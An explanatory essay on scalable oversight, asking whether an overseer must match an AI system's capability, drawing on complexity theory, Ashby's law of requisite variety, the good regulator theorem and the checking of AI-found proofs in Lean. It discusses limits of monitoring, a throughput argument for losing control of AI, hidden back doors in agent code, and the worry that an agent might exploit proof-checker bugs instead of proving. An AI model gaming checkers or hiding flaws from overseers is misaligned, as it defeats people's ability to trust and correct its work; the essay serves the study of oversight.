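# Whether an overseer must be as capable as the AI system it oversees

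## The question, and the ideas needed to answer it

An overseer is a person, program or model that checks the work of another system. In AI safety research, the overseen system is usually the more capable of the two, and many plans for safe AI depend on the hope that a weaker overseer can still do its job. It is an open question whether it can and what that requires, but there are partial answers from computer science, information theory and a growing number of experiments.

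A homeowner who pays an electrician to rewire her house faces a small version of this question. She could not have done the job herself, but she can flip every switch and use a cheap plug-in tester to check whether each socket has a working earth. She cannot see the joints behind the plaster, and would not recognize a bad one if she could. She can therefore verify only some properties of the work, and asking whether she is as skilled as the electrician does little to identify which ones.

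Researchers call the AI version of this problem scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as supervising AI systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a given task requires. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) sets this beside a 2016 definition, which concerns how to align a model in training with only a little human supervision. A programmer who is as good as a coding agent, but has one afternoon to review a month of its output, has the 2016 problem but not the 2022 one. The overseer does not have to be human. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the research as a search for techniques that may let less capable systems oversee and control more capable ones. Ordinary machine learning is a poor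 guide here because it relies heavily on labellers who are more capable than the model that learns from them, as the researcher Ansh points out in an essay on LessWrong.

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues wrote that no system yet broadly exceeded human abilities. In October 2026, OpenAI released, in one evening, 722 manuscripts that solve 372 major open problems in mathematics. *Open No More* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on Computational Complexity, says this was more progress in theoretical computer science than in the previous three decades, although the AI solved under a tenth of the problems it received. Somebody has to check such work, and the methods for doing so lag behind. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a frontier lab using scalable oversight protocols in production, and no literature on extending human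 oversight to large volumes of AI output.

### Three meanings of capacity

"More capable" can mean at least three things, and an overseer may fall short in one while matching the overseen system in the others.

Capability can mean computation, information or skill. Computation is how many steps a machine can run, or how many pages a person can read, before the decision is due. An overseer's compute budget is the amount of computation available to it. Information is what the overseer or the system knows. An electrician who wired a house knows what is behind its walls, and an AI agent may have read files that its overseer never opened. Skill is the ability to turn information and time into a right answer. A novice and a grandmaster looking at the same chessboard for the same time have the same information about the position but differ in skill. Skill is partly computation that somebody did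 earlier, as the grandmaster did over years of practice. The capability gap is how far the overseen system exceeds the overseer in any of these three, so a statement about the gap means little unless it specifies which.

Bowman and colleagues ran an experiment that separates a lack of information from a lack of time. In one task, people lacked information because the exam questions they answered often called for specialist knowledge. In the other, competent readers had only five minutes to answer questions about a short story of some 5,000 words, which ordinarily takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. In both tasks, they could question an AI chat assistant that was knowledgeable but often wrong. People with the assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

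So a person and a model together can outperform either one alone, which is encouraging, but the experiment was small. Five people worked on each task, with 100 questions apiece, and the researchers excluded one person per task who did better alone than the model, leaving four. The exclusion was reasonable because the design needs people who lack something the model has. The assistant was also unreliable, but nobody had set it up to mislead them.

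*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) names two situations in which human supervision fails to scale: the agent acts faster than a person can review, or it works outside the reviewer's expertise. These problems need different remedies. A faster reviewer, or several reviewers, may solve the first, but adding reviewers who also lack the expertise would not solve the second.

### Solving and checking

Computer science has a well-developed account of what an overseer can do when its only limitation is computing power. The account starts from the difference between solving a problem and checking a solution.

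Fortnow gives an example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Suppose a Meta employee has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. The number of possible groups of 300 among three billion users has more than 2,200 digits, and nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying them all. But if a stranger hands the employee a list of 300 names, the employee only has to look up 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 pairs, which a laptop can do quickly.

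The list is a certificate, which is extra material that makes a claim easy to check. The stranger's honesty doesn't matter to an overseer, because no list will pass the check if no such group exists. But the stranger has to supply the list. If a brilliant and possibly dishonest source says only "yes, there is such a group," the employee is no closer to knowing whether one exists.

To say which problems allow this, theorists measure how the number of steps grows with the size of the input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if that number grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. For n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ, which is exponential, is more than 10³⁰. Theorists usually use polynomial time as a rough stand-in for "feasible". If the group size is fixed at 300, for example, trying every group of users takes on the order of n³⁰⁰ steps, which is polynomial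 but far too many to carry out.

Four classes of yes-or-no question come up repeatedly in the theory of oversight.

- P contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time. Does a chain of friendships connect two given users? Start from one of them, mark all the friends, then the friends of friends, and see whether the other turns up.
- NP contains the questions where every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. Does the network contain a group of k users who are all friends, where k is part of the input? The certificate is the group.
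- co-NP is the mirror image: every "no" has such a certificate. Is the network free of any group of k mutual friends? One group proves the answer is no. For a "yes", nobody knows a certificate that is always short.
- PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. An example comes from Hex, a board game in which two players take turns to fill cells and each tries to connect two opposite sides. From a half-played position, can the player to move force a win? A game on an n-by-n board lasts at most n² moves, so a computer can play out one line at a time, wipe the memory and start on the next. It needs little space and possibly an absurd amount of time.

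P lies inside both NP and co-NP, and both lie inside PSPACE. The Hex question shows why PSPACE is difficult for an overseer. The obvious certificate for "this player can force a win" is a complete strategy, with a reply to everything the opponent might do, and it would be far too long to read.

Whether P and NP differ is still an open question, as Fortnow wrote on 3 December 2026. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that most computer scientists believe they do. Nobody has proved that NP and co-NP differ either. Such a proof would also show that P and NP differ, because swapping the "yes" and "no" answers to a problem in P gives another problem in P.

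Beliefs about exactly how hard these problems are can turn out to be wrong. 3-SAT is the problem of choosing true or false for n variables so that every one of a list of three-part conditions holds. Since 1999 theorists had relied on the exponential-time hypothesis, under which any algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI proved the hypothesis false. The new algorithm, which Fortnow describes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), has an exponent that grows roughly as n log log n / √(log n), a little more slowly than n. Its running time is still far from polynomial, so the gap between solving and checking 3-SAT remains, though it is somewhat narrower than people had assumed.

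These classes also describe worst cases and growth rates, while a real overseer has one input and fixed resources. Much of what an AI system produces is not an answer to a yes-or-no question with an easily checked certificate, which is one reason people still dispute whether checking is generally easier than producing. Ansh sorts tasks into those humans can do, those they can only evaluate, and those they can neither do nor evaluate, but warns against reading this as a scale of difficulty. Humans may be able to evaluate work in one field and not another simply because more people have worked in the first field for longer.

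### What the evidence contains and what an observer can get out of it

Multiplying two 1,024-bit prime numbers, each a little over 300 decimal digits long, gives a 2,048-bit product. Every whole number above one breaks down into primes in only one way, so the product determines the two primes. An observer with unlimited computation would know both primes with certainty from the product alone.

No publicly known method lets an ordinary, non-quantum computer find the two prime factors of such a 2,048-bit number in any feasible time. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher set the current public record, 896 bits, in September 2026 using the company's model Claude and idle graphics processors. The tracking site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) extrapolates that a 2,048-bit number would be about 35 billion times harder to factor. But anyone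 given the two primes can confirm them with one multiplication. By the schoolbook method, this takes about a million one-bit products, which a laptop can compute in a fraction of a second.

Two terms distinguish these situations. Available information is what an observer with unlimited computation could infer from its evidence. Extractable information is what an observer can infer from the same evidence within its compute budget, and theorists have developed formal measures of it. The pair of primes adds no available information, because the product already determines them, but it raises the extractable information from almost nothing to everything. As in the factoring case, an overseer can have a complete record of what a system did and still lack the compute to learn what it needs from that record.

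The words "publicly known" are needed because Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December 2026 that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods. Outsiders disagree about whether to worry about RSA, a widely used encryption system that depends on products of two large primes. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects some of the reactions. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had received a briefing, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, a rival technique, is affected. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda guessed that common elliptic curves are in trouble and that RSA might be fine for now.

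If someone does have a fast factoring method, the available information in a 2,048-bit product is the same as before, but people with the method can extract more of it. Extractable information depends on the observer, and a better algorithm can suddenly increase it.

### Showing a flaw and showing there is none

If somebody claims that a program crashes on one particular 64-bit number, you can check by running it on that number. Finding the number may take great skill, but confirming the crash takes none. Checking by testing that the program never crashes would mean trying all of the roughly 18 billion billion possible inputs, which would take about 585 years at a billion tests a second. This illustrates the contrast between NP and co-NP. A flaw serves as its own certificate that a flaw exists, while the claim that there is no flaw covers every place one could be.

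This is a tendency, with exceptions in both directions. Some claims of absence have short certificates. To show that a large number has no prime factor below a thousand other than 3 and 7, it is enough to list all its prime factors. A computer can multiply them together and confirm in polynomial time that each one is prime, and because prime factorization is unique, there can be no others. Similarly, a proof written in a formal language has finitely many steps, and a program can check each of them. In these cases somebody has found a structure that covers all the possibilities at once. For an arbitrary program or plan, there may be no such structure, or nobody may have found it.

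A flaw is easy to confirm only if the overseer can recognise it. When a second electrician tells the homeowner that a junction box has the wrong kind of connector, the homeowner knows exactly where the alleged fault is but still cannot tell who is right, because she lacks the skill to judge the connector.

Cryptographers have to support a claim of absence without a certificate for it. A cipher is secure if no feasible attack exists, and in practice the evidence for that is a long history of failed attacks. Anthropic and OpenAI describe it as best practice for systems to "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". But a failed attack is evidence only about attackers roughly as strong as the one who failed. The two companies say the weaknesses they reported had "always existed", though human cryptographers had failed for years to find them.

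Most of the assurances people want about AI systems are claims about every case. For example, the claim that an agent's 10,000-line change to a program contains no back door covers every line, and the claim that a model will never help anyone build a weapon covers every conversation. A strong assistant can refute such a claim by showing a weak overseer a single counterexample. If the assistant reports none, the overseer learns only that the assistant either found none or withheld what it found.

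## Ashby's law of requisite variety

The oldest formal argument that an overseer has to match the system it oversees comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby asked what a regulator, such as a thermostat or a pilot in gusty weather, needs to hold an outcome steady against disturbances. He proved that, under a certain condition, a regulator needs as many different responses as there are different disturbances. He called this the law of requisite variety, where variety means the number of distinct possibilities. The law is much narrower than the claim some writers on AI use it to support, that humans cannot control systems more capable than themselves.

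### A game with a table

Ashby presents the law as a game. One player, D (for disturbance), picks a row of a table. The other player, R (for regulator), sees the row and picks a column. The letter where the row and column meet is the outcome.

| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | b | a | c |
| **2** | a | c | b |
| **3** | c | b | a |

Suppose R wants the outcome a. R answers row 1 with β, row 2 with α and row 3 with γ, and wins every time. R could also force b or c with this table.

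The law concerns tables in which no outcome appears twice in the same column, so if R gives the same response to two different disturbances, it gets two different outcomes. If the table has c columns, a single outcome can therefore cover at most c rows. If it has r rows, R will be left with at least r/c different outcomes.

For example, suppose a machine can have 12 kinds of fault, which push a pointer 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 12 notches too high. The operator has four buttons, which turn the pointer back by 1, 2, 3 or 4 notches. She can fully correct the first four faults. With faults 5 to 8, she can bring the pointer to four notches too high, and with faults 9 to 12, to eight notches too high. That makes 12/4 = 3 outcomes, the fewest possible with four buttons. She would need 12 buttons to put the pointer in the same place every time.

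The division becomes a subtraction when variety is measured in bits. A choice among n possibilities has log₂ n bits of variety, so the 12 faults have 3.58 bits, the four buttons have 2 bits, and the remaining outcomes have at least 1.58 bits, which is log₂ 3. Ashby's slogan "only variety can destroy variety" summarizes the general rule V_O ≥ V_D − V_R, where V_D, V_R and V_O are the varieties of the disturbances, responses and outcomes in bits.

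The law sets a minimum number of distinct outcomes, and a regulator may do much worse. Ashby's illustration has nine rows and three columns, so the minimum is three outcomes. But five of the nine rows share no outcomes with one another, so the regulator cannot get below five.

Ashby pointed out that no invention could overturn the law, because it is a fact about arrangements in a table and does not depend on experiment. He compared it to the fact that four objects can form a square and three cannot. People can still reasonably dispute whether a real case of oversight looks like one of these tables.

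### The regulator as a channel

Ashby also tied the law to a theorem by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. When noise corrupts a message, a second line can carry corrections, but the amount of noise they can remove is limited by how much information that line can carry. In Ashby's version, the noise is the disturbance and the correction line is the regulator. The message carries no information, because the goal is to keep the outcome constant. A regulator's capacity to regulate therefore cannot exceed its capacity to carry information.

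An exercise in the book applies this limit to a general facing ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. His reports come through ten signallers, who each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day at 2 bits a letter. Together they can send him 576,000 bits a day, against 10 million bits of enemy manoeuvre. Even with complete information about the enemy, he could dictate only 360,000 bits of orders in a twelve-hour day. Ashby's 1958 paper *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* argues that complex systems send their observers far more information than physicists or chemists have to handle, and that this limit is therefore likely to govern the choice of strategy.

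Shannon's mathematics also gives a more exact version of the law. The entropy of a variable, written H, is the average number of bits it takes to specify its value. If E is the outcome, the bound becomes

H(E) ≥ H(D) − [H(R) − H_D(R)],

where H_D(R) is the uncertainty that remains about the response once you know the disturbance. The bracket measures how much the response depends on the disturbance. If the operator has 12 buttons but presses them at random, knowing the fault tells you nothing about which button she will press, so the bracket is zero and she regulates nothing. Owning enough buttons is therefore not sufficient, because the regulator must also match them to the faults. In Ashby's game this part is free, since R sees D's move before choosing.

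### One response for many faults

Suppose the operator's four buttons turn the pointer back by 2, 5, 8 or 11 notches instead. For any of the 12 faults, she can now bring the pointer to within one notch of the right place. She still can't get below three outcomes, but if the machine runs properly with the pointer one notch off, four responses are enough to deal with all 12 faults. Ashby allowed for this by counting a regulator as successful if it keeps the outcome within an acceptable set, which can have many members.

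Now suppose a single button marked "stop" replaces all four. Pressing it turns the machine off, whichever fault occurs. If "off" is acceptable for every fault, one response is enough for all 12. This does not break the law, because "off" appears 12 times in the same column and the condition on the table no longer holds.

Ashby gave a version of the bound for such cases. If each outcome appears k times in a column, the minimum number of outcomes falls from r/c to r/(kc), or in bits to V_D − log₂ k − V_R. With "stop", r and k are both 12 and c is 1, so the minimum is one outcome. One of his exercises has the same structure, with a table of five disturbances and four responses. The third column gives outcome *a* for each of the first four disturbances, so if the fifth never occurs, R can pick that column every time without knowing which disturbance occurred.

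Passive buffering by the environment can also reduce the number of different responses a regulator needs. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry on the Principia Cybernetica website, adds a term K for this buffering, so that V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K. Ashby's examples were a tortoise, whose shell blocks bites and blows without distinguishing between them, and a fencer, who wears no armour and has to parry each thrust. A computer with no network connection acts like a shell around an AI agent. As long as the isolation holds, the overseer doesn't need a separate response to each message the agent might try to send.

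Whether "stop" is an acceptable response depends on what the AI is doing. It is acceptable for a coding agent whose changes nobody has merged yet, but not for a system landing an aircraft. It also has to come in time. Ashby's game assumes that the regulator finishes acting before the outcome starts to form, but an overseer who halts an agent after it has emailed out a customer database cannot get the data back. An overseer who always presses "stop" gets no work out of the system, so she needs at least two responses, "stop" and "continue", and some way of telling which one to use.

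### Whether a good regulator must be a model

A later theorem appears to demand much more of an overseer. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) concluded that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. If "model" has its everyday meaning here, an overseer of a very capable system would presumably have to be very capable too, because it would have to model that system faithfully.

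The system is in some state S, the regulator takes an action R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. A regulator is optimal if it minimizes the entropy of Z, making outcomes as predictable as possible. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator always takes the same action when the system is in the same state.

To see why, imagine a heating controller that on one kind of cold day sometimes runs the boiler high, which gives 21 °C, and sometimes low, which gives 18 °C. Over the whole year, one of these temperatures is at least as common as the other. Say it is 21 °C. If the controller always ran the boiler high on such days, 21 °C would become more common and 18 °C less common. This change always lowers the entropy of the temperature distribution, so the original controller was not optimal. An optimal controller can alternate only between actions that lead to the same temperature.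 Since alternating between them has no effect on the temperature, the simplest optimal controller always takes the same action on the same kind of day.

Conant and Ashby's proof shows only that the regulator's action is a function of the system's state, assuming the regulator sees that state perfectly. Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, calls it misleading to claim that the regulator must be a model of the system. Some functions give the same value for every state, and Harwood does not think it sensible to call a regulator that follows such a function a model. For example, a regulator that always presses the machine's "stop" button reduces the entropy of the outcome to zero, the best possible result by the theorem's standard, but contains no information about the machine.

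Another oddity of that standard is that a thermostat that reliably holds a living room at 350 °F counts as a good regulator, because it produces very low entropy.

Conant and Ashby were more careful in the body of their paper than in its title. They admitted that "model" has so many possible definitions that choosing the right one could make almost any claim seem true. They also noted that some optimal regulators are not models, though those are needlessly complex.

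In the comments under Harwood's post, Richard Kennaway objected that a real thermostat senses the outcome, the room's temperature, rather than the weather outside. In his view, the theorem does not cover thermostats or any other control system that senses what it controls. Conant and Ashby had considered such regulators and believed the theorem applied to them, but thought they were inferior. A regulator that senses the outcome reacts only once the outcome has started to go wrong, so some variation always gets through. Similarly, an overseer who works from incident reports can do useful work with very little understanding of the AI, but she cannot prevent the first incident.

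Later work tries to preserve part of the slogan. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) proves a version for regulators with imperfect knowledge of their environment. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks without any apparent model, which suggests that the 1970 theorem does not easily extend beyond its restricted set-up. They then use a different argument to support a similar intuition. Good regulators may therefore involve models in some defensible sense, but the 1970 proof does not show that an overseer needs a detailed model of the system it oversees.

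### The argument from human throughput

An argument on LessWrong uses the law of requisite variety to conclude that humans will lose control of AI because they cannot think fast enough. The scenario is a team of people overseeing an AI system with at least human-level ability at most tasks. Even if the AI is completely truthful, spots potential problems perfectly, and asks the team whenever it is unsure, the team can answer only a limited number of questions a day. As the system grows, four outcomes are possible.

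- The variety of the problems keeps growing and the team cannot keep up. Humans lose control even though the AI wants them to have it.
- The variety keeps growing, but people enhance their own minds and keep pace.
- The system becomes more complex, but the number of important decisions that people have to make per day stays about the same. On this argument, that would take extraordinary luck.
- The variety has a ceiling, so people can give the AI a finite amount of information about what they want and then leave it to get on with the job. That amount might be small, if the AI's concepts are close to ours. It might also be about as large as a complete description of a human brain, in which case the AI may end up having to consult people, or simulations of them, on major decisions.

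The argument is right that throughput can be a hard limit. Ashby put printed English at about 10 bits a word and reading speed at about 200 words a minute. At that rate a person takes in 2,000 bits a minute, or 960,000 in an eight-hour day. Suppose a fleet of agents raises two million independent yes-or-no questions a day, yes and no are equally likely to be right, and a wrong answer always makes a difference. An overseer who has to answer them all from what she reads will let through more than a million bits of disturbance a day, however wise she is.

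But the result depends heavily on those assumptions. If the right answer is "yes" 99 times in 100, each question carries only about 0.08 bits, and the whole day's questions come to about 160,000 bits, a sixth of what she can read. However, somebody has to go through the two million questions and tell her which are the exceptions. The argument assumes she has an AI that does this honestly and without mistakes, which lets her cover many more questions with her limited throughput. Otherwise, she has to find the exceptions herself.

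A bigger or cleverer system also doesn't automatically require more responses from its overseer. Proponents of the argument define requisite variety as the size of the smallest set of responses that includes an acceptable one for every disturbance. If "stop" is always acceptable, the requisite variety is therefore one, however capable the system is. To show that growth leads to loss of control, one has to show that the new problems need new responses. Sometimes they do, for instance if an AI takes over ten more factories and people want a say in what each of them makes.

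Ashby's book contains both an early version of the throughput argument and a way around it. He claims that Hitler's control over Germany, so far as it was regulation, amounted to only one man-power. But he then separates the controller, who chooses the target, from the regulator, which deals with the disturbances. If the regulator is perfect and obeys, the controller has complete control over the outcome without handling any disturbance. A taxi passenger who picks one of 100,000 addresses supplies about 17 bits, and the driver deals with every pedestrian and red light on the way. This arrangement, which is close to the fourth scenario, works only if the driver is really going to the address, and a passenger who doesn't know the city may find that hard to check.

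The law cannot help with that, because variety counts possibilities and doesn't measure intelligence or difficulty. A lottery machine that draws six balls from 49 has about 14 million possible results, or almost 24 bits of variety, but no intelligence. In a typical chess position each side has a few dozen legal moves, so a beginner facing the best chess program has about as much variety as the program does, but she loses because she can't tell which move is right. Someone reviewing a 10,000-line change for a back door needs only two responses, accept and reject, but may be unable to work out which to give even with all the code in front of her.

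## Checking mathematics found by AI

On 20 July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) report in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* that he credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable, an AI model from Anthropic, with work that led to the answer. Mathematicians had failed for decades to settle the conjecture, but others confirmed the counterexample the same day.

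### Multiplying out a counterexample

The conjecture concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another using only polynomials. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume around a point. Where the determinant is not zero, the map sends points that are very close together to different places. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map has a polynomial inverse, so it never sends two points to the same place, however far apart they are.

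Terence Tao gives the counterexample in full in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new. With the variables renamed, it is

F(x, y, z) = ( (1+xy)³z + y²(1+xy)(4+3xy), y + 3x(1+xy)²z + 3xy²(4+3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z ).

To check it, you first need two points with the same output. At (0, 0, −1/4) almost every term vanishes and the output is (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2, so the first coordinate is (−1/2)³ × 13/2 + 9/4 × (−1/2) × (−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. The other two coordinates are zero, so the outputs match.

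You then find the determinant by working out the nine partial derivatives, combining them by the standard rule for a three-by-three determinant, and multiplying out the brackets. Everything cancels except −2, so expanding one polynomial proves that the determinant is constant across infinitely many points. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives a few lines of Mathematica that verify the example.

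Finding the map was far harder. It has degree seven, so its determinant could have degree 18, with about 1,300 coefficients that all have to vanish. The map consists of three polynomials in three variables, each with only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao concludes that a brute-force search was highly unlikely to find it.

He also explains where the map comes from. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three different linear factors, and any of the three can serve as the linear polynomial, so three different inputs give the same output. One step of the construction still has no geometric explanation that fully satisfies him, but people could know that the conjecture was false without any explanation.

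### Reading a proof in prose

Two months earlier, an internal OpenAI model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The conjecture says that among n points in a plane, at most n^(1+o(1)) pairs can be exactly one unit apart, where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. This limit grows barely faster than n. OpenAI (2026) announced that the model had proved that infinitely many sets of points have at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, for some fixed δ above zero.

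The disproof of the unit distance conjecture is also a counterexample, but nobody can check it by plugging in numbers. The conjecture is about what happens as the number of points, n, grows without limit, so no single set of points can refute it. The disproof has to be an argument that covers infinitely many sets. These sets are also enormous. In the version in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), δ is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, so n would need about 5 × 10³⁶ digits for n^δ to reach even 2.

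The argument starts from a regular grid of points. If a step of length one in some direction always leads from one grid point to another, that step alone gives about as many unit-distance pairs as there are points. A suitably scaled square grid has several such steps. The model replaced it with grids built from number fields, which are extensions of the ordinary fractions, and let the degree of the fields grow. The numbers of points and unit steps then both grow exponentially with the degree. With the right fields, there are enough steps to give the extra factor of n^δ, even after allowing for points near the edge.

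According to Computational Complexity, Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the model's proof first. Nine outside mathematicians then wrote a shorter version, in which the proof takes about four pages. The model's proof controlled many prime numbers at once, but one of the nine, Will Sawin, saw after reading it that a single prime was enough. The nine could simplify the proof partly because most of its tools were already in the literature, which they knew well. They could follow every step even though they had not found the proof themselves.

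Expert readers are scarce, though, and small mistakes in prose can be easy to miss. A sign error has led to the retraction of three of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts from October 2026.

### The kernel of a proof assistant

A proof assistant is a program that checks each step of a proof, written in a formal language, against the basic rules of logic. Until recently, people had to translate proofs into that language by hand. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on how densely spheres can pack, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover Formalized Planar Unit Problem Disprove* (2026) announced a formal version of the unit distance disproof eight days after OpenAI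 published the original. In December 2026, when Google DeepMind proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory, a computer had already checked the main theorems.

Most mathematicians who check mathematics found by AI use a proof assistant called Lean. A small part of it, the kernel, decides whether a proof is valid. The lecture notes *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, from Peano Lab, explain that an untrusted program can search for a proof in any way, as long as it writes out a certificate for an independent checker to validate.

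Suppose the kernel has already accepted p as a proof that any whole number divisible by 4 is even, and q as a proof that 12 is divisible by 4. An AI then offers "p applied to 12 and q" as a proof that 12 is even. The kernel looks up what p requires, substitutes 12 for the general number, confirms that q proves exactly "12 is divisible by 4", and accepts the result. If q had proved that 12 is divisible by 3, the kernel would have rejected the step, even though 12 is even. A long proof consists of many such steps, and at the end the kernel compares what they prove with the theorem as stated.

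The rules are fixed, so the kernel does not have to become larger or more capable when the source of the proofs does. It applies the same rules to a student's homework as to a theorem about fluid flow that 10,000 OpenAI agents found in September 2026, according to Quanta Magazine. Longer proofs do take more time and memory to check. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog Xena, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, describes trying to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His own machine ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes.

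The kernel is also software and can have bugs. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you keep halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding 1, you always reach 1. The kernel accepted the disproof only because of a bug. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it three days later to a short proof of "False", a statement that no sound system can prove, and the developers released a fix within an hour of his report. Running a second checker helps, but the release notes in Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warn that a proof could exploit this bug and an unrelated one in another checker at the same time.

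### How volunteers checked the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns where the zeta function equals zero, and it bears on how evenly the prime numbers are spread. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes the release as 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no explanatory comments. Alpöge did not publish a conventional proof. A prose draft had run past 250,000 pages, which would take a specialist 34 years to read at 20 pages a day.

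Volunteers checked the Lean version in about a day. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities explain how they applied four tests that Buzzard had set out the week before. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics, which human experts review.)

They started with the statement. Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had examined carefully. It is short enough to put into words: every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the known "trivial" zeros and leaving out the point 1.

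Next, dozens of people compiled the code, and all obtained the same raw proof file.

The third test was whether the code proved that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's files with Mathlib's version and found them identical. One of them, Comparator, also confirms that the proof uses no axioms beyond a permitted list, according to its documentation on Ecosyste.ms. This prevents an author from proving a statement by adding it as an axiom.

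Finally, the volunteers checked the proof with Lean's own kernel and several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages. They ran these on an exported copy of the proof that could not run code, because a Lean source file can run programs, and a malicious one might interfere with the check.

Two of the checkers come with a mathematical proof, relative to standard set theory, that they can never accept a false theorem. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains why Breitner built one of them. In 2026 AI models had become very good at finding bugs, and some people worried that an agent asked for a difficult proof might look for a bug in the checker instead. Breitner has not seen an agent do this without being asked. A verified checker would protect against an agent that did, provided the proof about the checker is correct.

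Nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from beginning to end, so in that respect the overseers were far behind the AI system. But they understood the statement, and they had checkers they could trust and enough computing power to run them. They now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but not yet why, and checking the proof with a kernel cannot explain that.

### Whether the formal statement is the right one

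A kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what the mathematician intended. Buzzard gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Someone might write this in Lean as a claim about all natural numbers a, b and c. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement would be false. Anyone competent in both Lean and mathematics would notice the mistake.

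That mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement. A true statement that is weaker than intended is more dangerous, because it may have a valid proof. Of the 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, about 38 have code that never states the paper's main theorem. One paper settles a question in algebra from 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved these main theorems, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that a computer had checked its main result.

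How much a person has to read depends on the definitions behind the statement. The Riemann hypothesis required little reading because Mathlib already had the definitions it needed. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He considers the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that the definitions are right. This is reasonable because a careless error would probably have made the theorem false, but the proof is much weaker evidence against an error that somebody designed to leave the theorem provable.

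### Programs that halt

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objects to drawing a general lesson from cases where checking is easy. He thinks problems in NP give people the idea that checking a solution is easier than producing one, but checking is easy by definition for those problems. They therefore support only the much weaker claim that checking is easier than producing among problems where checking is easy.

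His counterexample is the task of writing a computer program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops. Anybody can write one, but no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it halts. Suppose some program H could, and let D be a program that reads the text of another program and uses H to find out whether that program halts when given its own text as input. D runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if it is no. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of H's answer, so H is wrong and no such H can exist.

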